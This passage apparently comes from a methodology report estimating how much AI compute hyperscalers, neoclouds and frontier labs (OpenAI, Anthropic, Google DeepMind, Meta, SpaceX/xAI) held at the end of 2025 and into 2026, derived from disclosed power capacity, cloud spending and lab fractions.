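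Neoclouds account for much of the change. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected them to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, so a fall of eight percentage points in the hyperscalers' share of its sales would lower their share of new compute by about five points, if nothing else changed. Their 71% share of the total stock of AI compute may therefore have stopped rising. But the shift could be temporary. Nvidia expected Hyperscale growth to pick up again from November as supplies of its new Rubin chips increased, and Amazon has agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

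### When the designer sells the chip

Assigning every TPU to Google worked while Google only rented them out. But Anthropic has placed $21 billion of orders for TPUv7 chips directly with Broadcom, Google's supplier. Epoch AI believes Broadcom delivered few or none of these before 2026, so they don't affect the figures for the end of 2025.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has spoken of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, including its share of the other computing equipment, that is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic was using about 1.2 million H100e in total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects the order to take 10–20% of 2026 TPU production.

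The growth in chip sales suggests that the world will have 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. If so, counting Anthropic's TPUs as Google's would overstate the hyperscalers' share by almost three percentage points. Epoch AI plans to change its rule for 2026, but the ownership arrangements are complicated. The chips appear to be going to a data centre that Anthropic is developing with the cloud company Fluidstack.

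More outright sales may follow. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post from October, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer them to its cloud customers. It also reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments involve TPUs. That sum can't simply be counted as spending on chips Anthropic will own, because Anthropic also rents TPUs through Google's cloud.

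### Ownership and control

Even for chips already installed, "owner" can be ambiguous. Epoch AI assigns compute to the company that appears to control it, without checking who holds legal title. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own all or part of the site. Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI uses them, and Epoch AI counts them as Oracle's. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to SpaceX. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have joint owners.

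Hyperscalers can also control more compute than they own. Nvidia said in August 2026 that hyperscalers were buying capacity from neoclouds to add to their own. Meta, for example, has rented compute from CoreWeave and Google. Chips that Meta rents from CoreWeave count as CoreWeave's, so a growing neocloud share doesn't necessarily mean hyperscalers have less compute available.

The "Other" category accounts for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Neoclouds may own most of it, with the rest spread across businesses, research institutions and government-backed projects. Because "Other" is a remainder, errors in the estimates for other owners can also change its size. If Meta bought 11% of Nvidia's chips in 2025 and not 13%, the difference probably belongs either to another hyperscaler or to "Other". Nvidia's disclosures aren't precise enough to show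 which.

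## How much compute do OpenAI and Anthropic rent?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million. Neither lab publishes a count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the electrical power of the data centres a lab uses or from what the lab pays cloud companies. Because Anthropic rents so much of its compute, it spends relatively little on property and equipment. That spending was $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure.

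### From gigawatts to chips

AI chips draw a fairly predictable amount of power, so the IT power of a data centre shows roughly how many it can run. An H100 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server around it. Epoch AI adds about 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, which makes 1,453 watts. On the same basis a GB200 draws 2,090 watts, but it counts as 2.53 H100e. For each type of chip,

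H100e = IT power ÷ watts per chip × H100e per chip

One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

To use this, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI has. It assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. This is reasonable because OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips until the end of 2025. OpenAI also rents mostly on multi-year contracts, so it keeps its old chips when it adds new ones.

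OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for three year-ends, which no other frontier lab has done:

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year, but its compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, because newer chips do more computation per watt. In 2025, OpenAI added 1,300 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply that about two-thirds of this power went to Blackwell chips and the rest to Hoppers, which would add 1.05 million and 0.3 million H100e respectively. Together with the 386,000 H100e from the year before, that makes 1.73 million, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate.

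The result depends quite a lot on the mix of new chips. OpenAI would have had 1.96 million H100e if they had all been GB200s, and 1.28 million if they had all been Hoppers. A lab that gets new chips earlier than the average customer would be closer to the higher number.

Epoch AI uses the Monte Carlo method to combine this uncertainty with others. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 90% of results form the interval, which runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI. The next table shows how much each input alone could change the 2025 estimate.

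| Input | Range | Effect on OpenAI's H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 1.9 GW means IT power or the whole facility | 0.73–1.05 | −26% to +6% |
| Time between sale and installation | 0.5–2 quarters | −17% to +16% |
| Power for equipment outside the servers | 0–35% | −16% to +14% |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | 0.90–1.20 | −13% to +15% |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 GW | ±34 MW | −2% to +2% |

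The first input could change the estimate most, but Epoch AI gives it only a 10% chance of mattering. A whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment, so OpenAI would have far fewer chips if its 1.9 GW included those overheads. Epoch AI thinks the figure probably covers only computing equipment (IT power), partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because the alternative gives just over 1 million H100e, which it finds surprisingly low. The second reason would be weak without independent evidence about OpenAI's size, because it means choosing an input based on the result.

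Rounding hardly affects the 2025 figure but has a larger effect on earlier years. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, rounded to 0.2 GW, could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so its compute could be a quarter higher or lower from rounding alone. This makes the 17-fold growth over two years less certain than the 2025 total.

Nvidia's annual report provides a loose check on the estimate for OpenAI. Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed "a meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting compute from Nvidia's customers. Companies often mention a customer this way when it accounts for 10% of revenue, though Nvidia gave no number. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the more than 13 million that Nvidia had sold by then.

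### From a cloud bill to chips

The second method starts from money. A year has 8,760 hours, so

H100e = spending per year ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The calculation has to use the lab's rate of spending at the end of the year. Dividing the whole year's bill by the price would give its average compute for the year, which understates the year-end figure for a fast-growing lab that spends much more in December than in January.

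For example, Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Anthropic's compute at that date is estimated from its spending. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, 2.7 times as much. If spending grew at a constant rate, Anthropic was spending about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks growth was probably faster later in 2025, which lowers the estimate for the start of that year to $3.58 billion a year.

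Epoch AI uses a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year rentals of H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signs longer contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon. At $1.95 an hour, an H100e costs about $17,100 a year, so $3.58 billion pays for 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

The same method puts OpenAI at 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 (1.14 million to 2.41 million), based on its reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This is only 6% below the estimate from power, and this independent evidence makes it more believable that the 1.9 GW refers to IT power.

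For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000) and the power method gives 386,000. If OpenAI's spending grew at a constant rate between the two bills, it was spending about $10 billion a year by then. With only 386,000 H100e, it would have been paying about $3 an hour for each, well above the market price. The gap could exist because spending grew late in 2025, because the bill included things other than AI chips, such as storage, or because the 0.6 GW was rounded down. The intervals overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly, while the spending method requires assumptions about timing and price.

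### Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts

The estimate of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 comes from its main rival, OpenAI. In a memo to investors, described in taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW and itself at 1.9 GW. OpenAI had to estimate Anthropic's capacity from outside, and it had a reason to choose a low number because it wanted to show a large lead. Epoch AI therefore uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

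The second difficulty is that Anthropic uses three main families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI finds that the TPUs and Nvidia chips have very similar efficiency, and treats them as one group with 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 provides only 754. With Trainium2 at 52% of the power, the calculation is

average efficiency = 0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per megawatt

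compute = 1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The factor of 1.01 is the median adjustment for Trainium2's true power draw, which Amazon has not published. The 1,377 megawatts is the median estimate of total power.

The Trainium2 share has little effect on the estimate. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from the power figure, and the final interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. The central estimate is about 7% of the roughly 16 million H100e that were running worldwide.

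### A bill that looks too small

Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at 74% of OpenAI's. If the bill is the better guide to how much compute Anthropic had, the total was much less than 1.19 million H100e, and OpenAI overstated its rival's capacity against its own interest.

The $6.8 billion is also unaudited. Epoch AI breaks it into $4.1 billion for research and training, which The Information reported, and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch AI calculated the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, assuming that the other 60% of revenue all went to compute. The revenue and margin figures date from December 2025, before the year's accounts were final.

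Better evidence came in October 2026, when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. Its compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter of 2026 accounted for $5.6 billion of that, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Epoch AI gives a figure of almost $10 billion for the third quarter.

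| Period | Anthropic's compute expense | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second half of 2025, if the year's total was $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $8.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.3 billion | $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $22 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | almost $10 billion | almost $40 billion |

Anthropic's spending doubled from each half-year to the next, which implies a rate of about $12 billion a year at the end of 2025. OpenAI's rate was then probably $24–27 billion, depending on whether we extend its growth from 2024 or use its plan for 2026. Anthropic was therefore spending about half as much as OpenAI, so timing explains a small part of the gap.

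A lower price could explain most of the rest. At $12 billion a year for 1.19 million H100e, Anthropic would have paid about $1.20 an hour for each. The same calculation for OpenAI gives $1.60 to $1.80. Anthropic's price would be a quarter to a third lower, which is plausible because so much of its compute comes from Trainium2s and TPUs. Anthropic also gets fewer H100e from each megawatt, so it has 74% of OpenAI's power but only 68% of its compute.

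The memo and the bill can therefore both be roughly right, but only if Anthropic got its chips that cheaply. If it paid $1.50 an hour, $12 billion would have bought about 0.9 million H100e, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval but near the bottom. The bill and the figures in the filing may also cover slightly different costs.

Anthropic's growth during 2025 is less certain for the same reason. The estimates rise 5.7-fold, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, but the first is based on spending and the second on power. Spending grew about 3.5-fold between the two dates. The remaining factor of about 1.6 depends on the price falling from $1.95 to $1.20, which nobody has observed directly.

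### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic with Trainium chips. The largest site is in Indiana, where Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2s by the end of 2025. These chips are equivalent to 470,000 H100s and draw over 600 megawatts. Because Amazon built the site for Anthropic, Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic uses all or nearly all of it.

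A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst attributes it to Anthropic too, but it is less clear that Anthropic is the only user. With some allowance for this, the two sites suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2. The power calculation gives about 545,000.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI chose the 52% Trainium2 share by looking at Rainier. The Indiana campus does provide a minimum that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. If Epoch AI has counted the campus's chips correctly, Anthropic had at least 470,000 H100e, or about 40% of the central estimate.

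Anthropic's Trainium2 compute also cannot exceed what Amazon had deployed for all customers by early 2026, which was 1.4 million chips, or about 920,000 H100e. If Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic used about 58% of those chips. Epoch AI considers that plausible because no other outside customer is nearly as large.

To reach 1.19 million, Anthropic must also have rented roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of TPUs and Nvidia chips from Google and Amazon. Anthropic is known to rent large numbers of both, but Epoch AI has no count of them comparable to the one for Rainier, so any error in the total is more likely to be in this half.

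### Third-party inference

The estimates for the two labs also treat some inference differently. Many businesses use Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models through a cloud company's platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock or similar platforms from Microsoft and Google.

Amazon bills customers for Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic is legally the seller. According to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic records everything the customer pays as its own revenue, then pays Amazon a fee for the chips and a share of the revenue. Anthropic gets extra capacity without signing a multi-year contract, but pays more for it. Amazon takes the risk that customers won't use the chips, and earns higher margins in return.

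OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft was almost the reverse. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips, kept 80% of the revenue and passed 20% to OpenAI, which recorded only that 20%. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing from these sales. But it has begun selling through Amazon on terms like Anthropic's.

Epoch AI follows each lab's accounting. It counts the chips that run Claude on other companies' platforms as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them and reports of its spending probably include them. It doesn't try to add the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, and thinks the 1.9 GW figure for OpenAI probably excludes them.

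One could reasonably count such chips under the lab, because they run its model and earn it money, just as its other inference chips do. But while the lab can switch the chips it rents itself to research, it may be unable to do so with these. They should therefore count for little in estimating how quickly a lab could develop a better model, but for more in estimating how much of the world's compute runs its models.

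Epoch AI estimates that the choice could change a lab's total by around 10–25%. For OpenAI, Microsoft's chips would add 25%, or about 440,000 H100e, in the high estimate. For Anthropic, Epoch AI works backwards from the revenue Anthropic shares with cloud companies, which was reportedly $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's total revenue. Cloud companies reportedly get about half of the gross margin on sales made through them. If that margin is 40–80%, their share is 20–40% of the price, so customers paid between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion for these sales.

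Epoch AI estimates that customers paid roughly $1 billion on these platforms, or 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue. Inference was about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending, so the chips on these platforms were roughly 10% of its compute. But Epoch AI also puts Anthropic's 2025 gross margin at 40%, the bottom of the range. At that margin, customers would have paid $1.8 billion, and the chips would have been about 16% of Anthropic's compute.

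The effect is larger when comparing the labs, because Epoch AI includes these chips for one and leaves them out for the other:

| Treatment of third-party inference, end of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each lab's accounting (Epoch AI) | 1.74M H100e | 1.19M H100e | 68% |
| Leave it out for both, at 10% for Anthropic | 1.74M | 1.07M | 61% |
| Count it for both, at 25% for OpenAI | 2.18M | 1.19M | 55% |

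Either consistent rule makes Anthropic look smaller next to OpenAI. Counting Microsoft's chips under OpenAI would also raise OpenAI's share of the world's running compute from about 11% to almost 14% and lower Microsoft's share by the same amount.

These platforms have grown since. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Amazon's Bedrock was earning $5.5 billion a year and that 80–90% or more of its customers used Anthropic's models. Anthropic's total revenue was then about $30 billion a year, so Bedrock alone may have provided around 15% of it. Its share of Anthropic's compute is smaller, because most of Anthropic's chips are still used for research. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

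### Spending and compute in 2026

Anthropic's compute spending tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but its compute grew more slowly. About $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went to chips rented under short-term commitments. Anthropic wrote in an amended filing that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on its longer contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

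This makes the spending method much harder to use. At $1.20 per H100e-hour, $40 billion a year would pay for 3.8 million H100e. But that price was already uncertain for 2025, and it can apply at most to the half of the spending under longer contracts, which would buy 1.9 million. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what it pays for the other half. As one indication of current prices, Google agreed to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour for GPUs from October 2026, assuming they are Blackwells. At that price, the short-term half adds only 0.5 million H100e. If short-term compute costs twice as much as the rest, it adds almost 1 million.

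Anthropic was therefore probably using about 2.4 to 2.9 million H100e in the third quarter, at least twice its total at the end of 2025. Known additions account for part of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus gained about 200,000 H100e in the first half of the year, and Anthropic took over SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with another 280,000.

OpenAI has published less about 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Since new chips provide more compute per dollar, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple, and had earlier suggested it would grow about fourfold. Growth in that range would give OpenAI 5 to 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. The higher prices Anthropic has been paying are a reason to doubt the upper end, unless OpenAI had already secured most of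 its capacity under long contracts.

Anthropic's spending is catching up with OpenAI's. If Anthropic only spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, it will have spent about $29 billion in 2026, almost 60% of OpenAI's planned $50 billion, up from 42% in 2025.

Forecasts of Anthropic's power capacity vary more. OpenAI estimated in its memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026, while some third parties expect 5 to 6 GW for each lab. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, Anthropic's third-quarter compute corresponds to 2.4 to 2.9 GW. Anthropic would have to grow by up to two-thirds by the end of the year to match OpenAI's estimate, and roughly double to reach 5 to 6 GW.

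## How much of Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's compute goes to their own AI labs?

Researchers can estimate OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute from their power capacity or their cloud bills. That doesn't work for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, because their parent companies buy chips for several purposes at once, and since May 2026 it no longer works for SpaceXAI either. Epoch AI instead estimates how many chips each parent has running and multiplies by the lab fraction, the part of those chips that the company's own frontier lab uses:

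lab's compute = parent's running chips × lab fraction + compute rented for the lab

| End of 2025 | Parent's running chips (H100e) | Lab fraction | Basis for the fraction | Lab's compute, with rentals (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.42M | 46% (32–67%) | One disclosure and two guesses | 1.58M |
| Meta | 1.72M | 52% (33–81%) | A guess from analysts' remarks | 996,000 |
| SpaceX | 554,000 | 100% | An assumption | 635,000 |

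The lab fraction is the least certain step in estimating a lab's compute from the chips its parent company owns. Outsiders can check a company's chip count against its suppliers' revenue or the power of its data centres, but neither shows how the company divides its chips. If Google's lab fraction were exactly 46%, the uncertainty about how many chips it has running would put DeepMind between 1.2 million and 2.1 million H100e. If the chip count were exact and only the fraction uncertain, the range would be 1.1 million to 2.3 million. For Meta the difference is proportionally larger, with ranges of 0.7 million to 1.2 million in the first case and 0.6 million to 1.4 million in the second.

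Companies can also change the fraction quickly. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that the company mostly uses TPUs internally and moves that capacity to where it is needed (Alphabet, 2026). An estimate for December 2025 could therefore be out of date by spring even if Google had bought no more chips.

### Google DeepMind

Google owned about 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of it was running. This is lower than the 80% worldwide because Google's fleet grew faster and a larger share of its chips were new. The estimate assumes that Google takes as long as other companies to install its chips, but Ashkenazi said Google tries to avoid leaving chips in a warehouse for months while it finishes a data centre. If Google succeeded and 88% of its chips were running, the top of Epoch AI's range, DeepMind would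 have had about 2 million H100e, assuming the same lab fraction.

To estimate the fraction, Epoch AI divides Google's compute into a Cloud half and an internal half:

lab fraction = cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal compute

= 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

DeepMind appears in both halves because Google Cloud rents chips to outsiders and also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, for business customers. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini app, and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Epoch AI counts all of these as DeepMind's compute, though Google may not in its own accounts.

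| Google's running compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | DeepMind | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.60M | 1.11M | 1.71M |
| Internal | 0.97M | 0.74M | 1.71M |
| Total | 1.57M | 1.85M | 3.42M |

Epoch AI's simulated median is 1.58 million H100e (90% range: 1.01 million to 2.55 million), or about 10% of the world's running compute.

Only the 50% for Cloud's share comes from a disclosure. Epoch AI takes the 2025 figure from a news report of Ashkenazi's remarks, and in the Alphabet transcript she expects "approximately half or just over half" of machine-learning compute to go to Cloud in 2026. She didn't specify whether this means half the power, half the cost or half the computing speed. The lab fraction isn't very sensitive to Cloud's share, since it would be 48% if that share were 40% and 44% if it were 60%. The two guesses affect the lab fraction much more.

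The first guess is DeepMind's share of Google Cloud's compute, which Epoch AI puts at 20–60%. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Google third in AI sales to businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic probably ran all its inference on less than 1 million H100e, so Gemini for businesses should have needed less than that. This gives an upper limit, but the central value of 35% is still a judgement.

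Google's mix of chips is another reason to think 35% isn't too low. If Google mostly uses TPUs internally, most of its Nvidia chips must serve Cloud customers. About 0.85 million H100e of Nvidia chips were running, which leaves only about 0.86 million H100e of TPUs in the Cloud half. If Gemini took 0.6 million of those, outside customers had just 0.26 million, and Anthropic alone rented large numbers of TPUs. That leaves little room for Gemini to have used more, unless Google also runs some of it on Nvidia chips.

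DeepMind's part of Cloud may have grown since. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's models processed 16 billion tokens (words or word fragments) a minute for customers using its programming interface directly, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. That is 60% growth in a quarter when the world's compute grew by perhaps 27%. But newer chips and models can process more tokens per H100e, and Google has also been renting more compute to Anthropic.

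### What DeepMind's research costs

DeepMind's share of internal compute, estimated at 57%, is the least certain input, with a range of 40–80%. The best financial evidence is the "Alphabet-level activities" line in Alphabet's accounts, which is mostly shared AI research but also includes philanthropy, legal costs and some fines. Epoch AI reports that this spending rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, and was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

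OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on compute, and by the end of the year it was using roughly 900,000 H100e for research. DeepMind gets more compute per dollar because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI puts Google's cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, or less than $8,760 a year. If half of the Alphabet-level spending went to compute, it would have paid for over 1 million H100e at the rate Google was spending by the end of 2025.

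Epoch AI thinks that may be too high, but still treats the spending as weak evidence for a research fleet of around 1 million H100e. If the fleet is that large, 57% is probably too low, because DeepMind would have only 0.97 million H100e in the internal half, leaving nothing for the Gemini app or the search summaries.

SemiAnalysis gives an even higher estimate, attributing roughly 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training, which presumably includes research. That would be 1.37 million H100e, or 80% of the half Google uses internally. Adding 35% of Cloud's compute would give DeepMind nearly 2 million H100e, before counting any consumer use of Gemini. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's even split, because it leaves little or no internal compute for anything else.

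Google has many uses for AI chips outside DeepMind, including advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars. Its advertising revenue is similar to Meta's. Epoch AI's central estimates leave about 0.74 million H100e for all of Google's other internal uses, compared with about 0.83 million for Meta's core business. If DeepMind's fraction were much above 46%, Google would have to run a comparable advertising business on far less compute than Meta.

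Some evidence suggests a higher share and some a lower one, so a range of one-third to two-thirds seems reasonable. That range is too wide to determine whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025. The central estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, is higher than DeepMind's, but DeepMind would match it if it received 51% of Google's compute.

DeepMind's growth is even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that the lab had 420,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so its compute would have grown 3.8-fold in a year. But Google did not disclose how it split its compute in 2024, so Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind's share was about 44%, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess". Nearly all of the estimated growth therefore comes from Google's chip purchases, and the estimate would not reflect a change in the company's priorities during 2025.

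### Meta and its recommender systems

Meta's lab competes for chips with the company's recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. These systems are large models with the same basic design as language models (the transformer), and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Meta attributes much of its 2025 growth to the trillions of recommendations these systems make every day. Its advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, so even a small improvement in the recommendations can justify a lot of compute.

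Meta hasn't published how it divides its chips. In early 2025 it said that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but Epoch AI explains that its lab could still have received more than half of the compute. Suppose 70% of the spending was on AI and 30% was on other things, all for the core business. If the core business got 51% in total, recommender systems got 21%, which is 30% of the AI spending, and the lab could have received the other 70%. If the core business got 80% in total, the lab received less than 30% of the AI spending.

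Analysts' estimates are closer to an even split. Some remarked offhand on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems. SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab, but the lab's total share also depends on what it had before. Epoch AI assumes the lab used 45% of Meta's running chips at the end of 2024. If it then received half of the additions, its share would have been 48% a year later, slightly below Epoch AI's central estimate of 52%.

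The only firm evidence for the 45% figure for 2024 is a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Meta built late that year to train frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 562,000 H100e running, so the cluster alone would have been 18% of the total, which makes a fraction far below 20% unlikely. But Meta may not have used the whole cluster for one model, since the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s.

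Meta's priorities also changed after the analysts made their estimates. The company hired many well-known researchers in 2025, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". He also promised it the most compute per researcher, but we can't calculate a total from that without knowing how many researchers Meta counts. These promises are a reason to put the fraction somewhat above the analysts' figures, but not far above. Epoch AI does put it somewhat higher, though it describes its choice as "pretty rough".

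If 52% of Meta's own compute went to its AI lab, the lab had 996,000 H100e (606,000 to 1.64 million), including some rented chips. Even the top of that range is below the central estimate for OpenAI, so Meta's lab probably wasn't the largest user, although Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented.

### What Meta rents

Meta's compute rentals were small at the end of 2025 but may grow. It had signed deals worth $14.2 billion with CoreWeave through 2031, $10 billion with Google over six years and $3 billion with the cloud company Nebius over five. It also reportedly agreed to pay Oracle $20 billion. If the Oracle deal also lasts six years, the four deals add up to $7–8 billion a year.

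Little of this capacity was available yet. CoreWeave's chief executive said Meta's capacity would come online in 2026. In the first quarter of that year, according to the company's accounts, only two customers each provided more than 10% of its $2 billion in revenue. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave less than $200 million a quarter, or at most a third of the full rate.

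Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that Meta was renting no compute at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that Meta was spending $1.06 billion a year on rentals, enough for about 91,000 H100e at $1.34 an hour each. At the same price, $7–8 billion a year would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, so the deals could add more than 60% to the lab's 2025 compute if Meta gave the lab all the rented compute. Epoch AI assumes it did in 2025 to keep the model simple, but Meta could use rented chips for recommendations.

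### Counting Colossus

Before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Estimating its compute was mostly a matter of counting chips at the two Colossus sites, and the company disclosed many of the numbers:

| Site, end of 2025 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells | 276,000 |
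| Colossus 2, first cluster | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 |
| Other sites and cloud rentals | Estimated from spending | 61,000 (30,000–122,000) |

The main uncertainty is a second cluster of 110,000 chips at Colossus 2, which Epoch AI thinks was complete by April 2026. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was already running on 31 December. SpaceX hasn't published a figure that would settle this. Its *S-1/A*, a June 2026 filing for its stock market listing, gives a capacity of 1.0 gigawatt, but for the end of March. SpaceX calculated this from the number of GPUs installed and the power each one needs, excluding cooling, so the figure measures IT power and includes idle chips.

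Epoch AI has published two totals that differ by only about 3%. Its methodology gives 635,000 H100e, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000, while its September 2026 announcement of the data gives 615,000, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000. The announcement's range starts slightly below the 554,000 that Epoch treats as certain in its methodology, so the two totals probably come from different versions of the model.

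SpaceX's lab fraction of 100% is also an assumption, though a safer one than those for Google and Meta. SpaceX's AI business includes the social network X, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract any chips for X.

### From user to landlord

That assumption stopped being true in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in July that SpaceX had reason to look for other ways to earn money from its chips because its model, Grok, was behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's in revenue and capability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for a lease that had grown to include part of Colossus 2.

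More customers followed. In June, Google signed its lease for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month, according to the terms quoted in robonomics' *SpaceX*. The start-up Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to Constantin's *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (2026). In September, after a further contract worth $1.11 billion a month with a customer SpaceX didn't name, its finance chief put the total at $41.1 billion a year, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). The four monthly fees add up to about the same amount, $41.2 billion a year.

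Anthropic has since expanded its lease. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents from October describe payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029.

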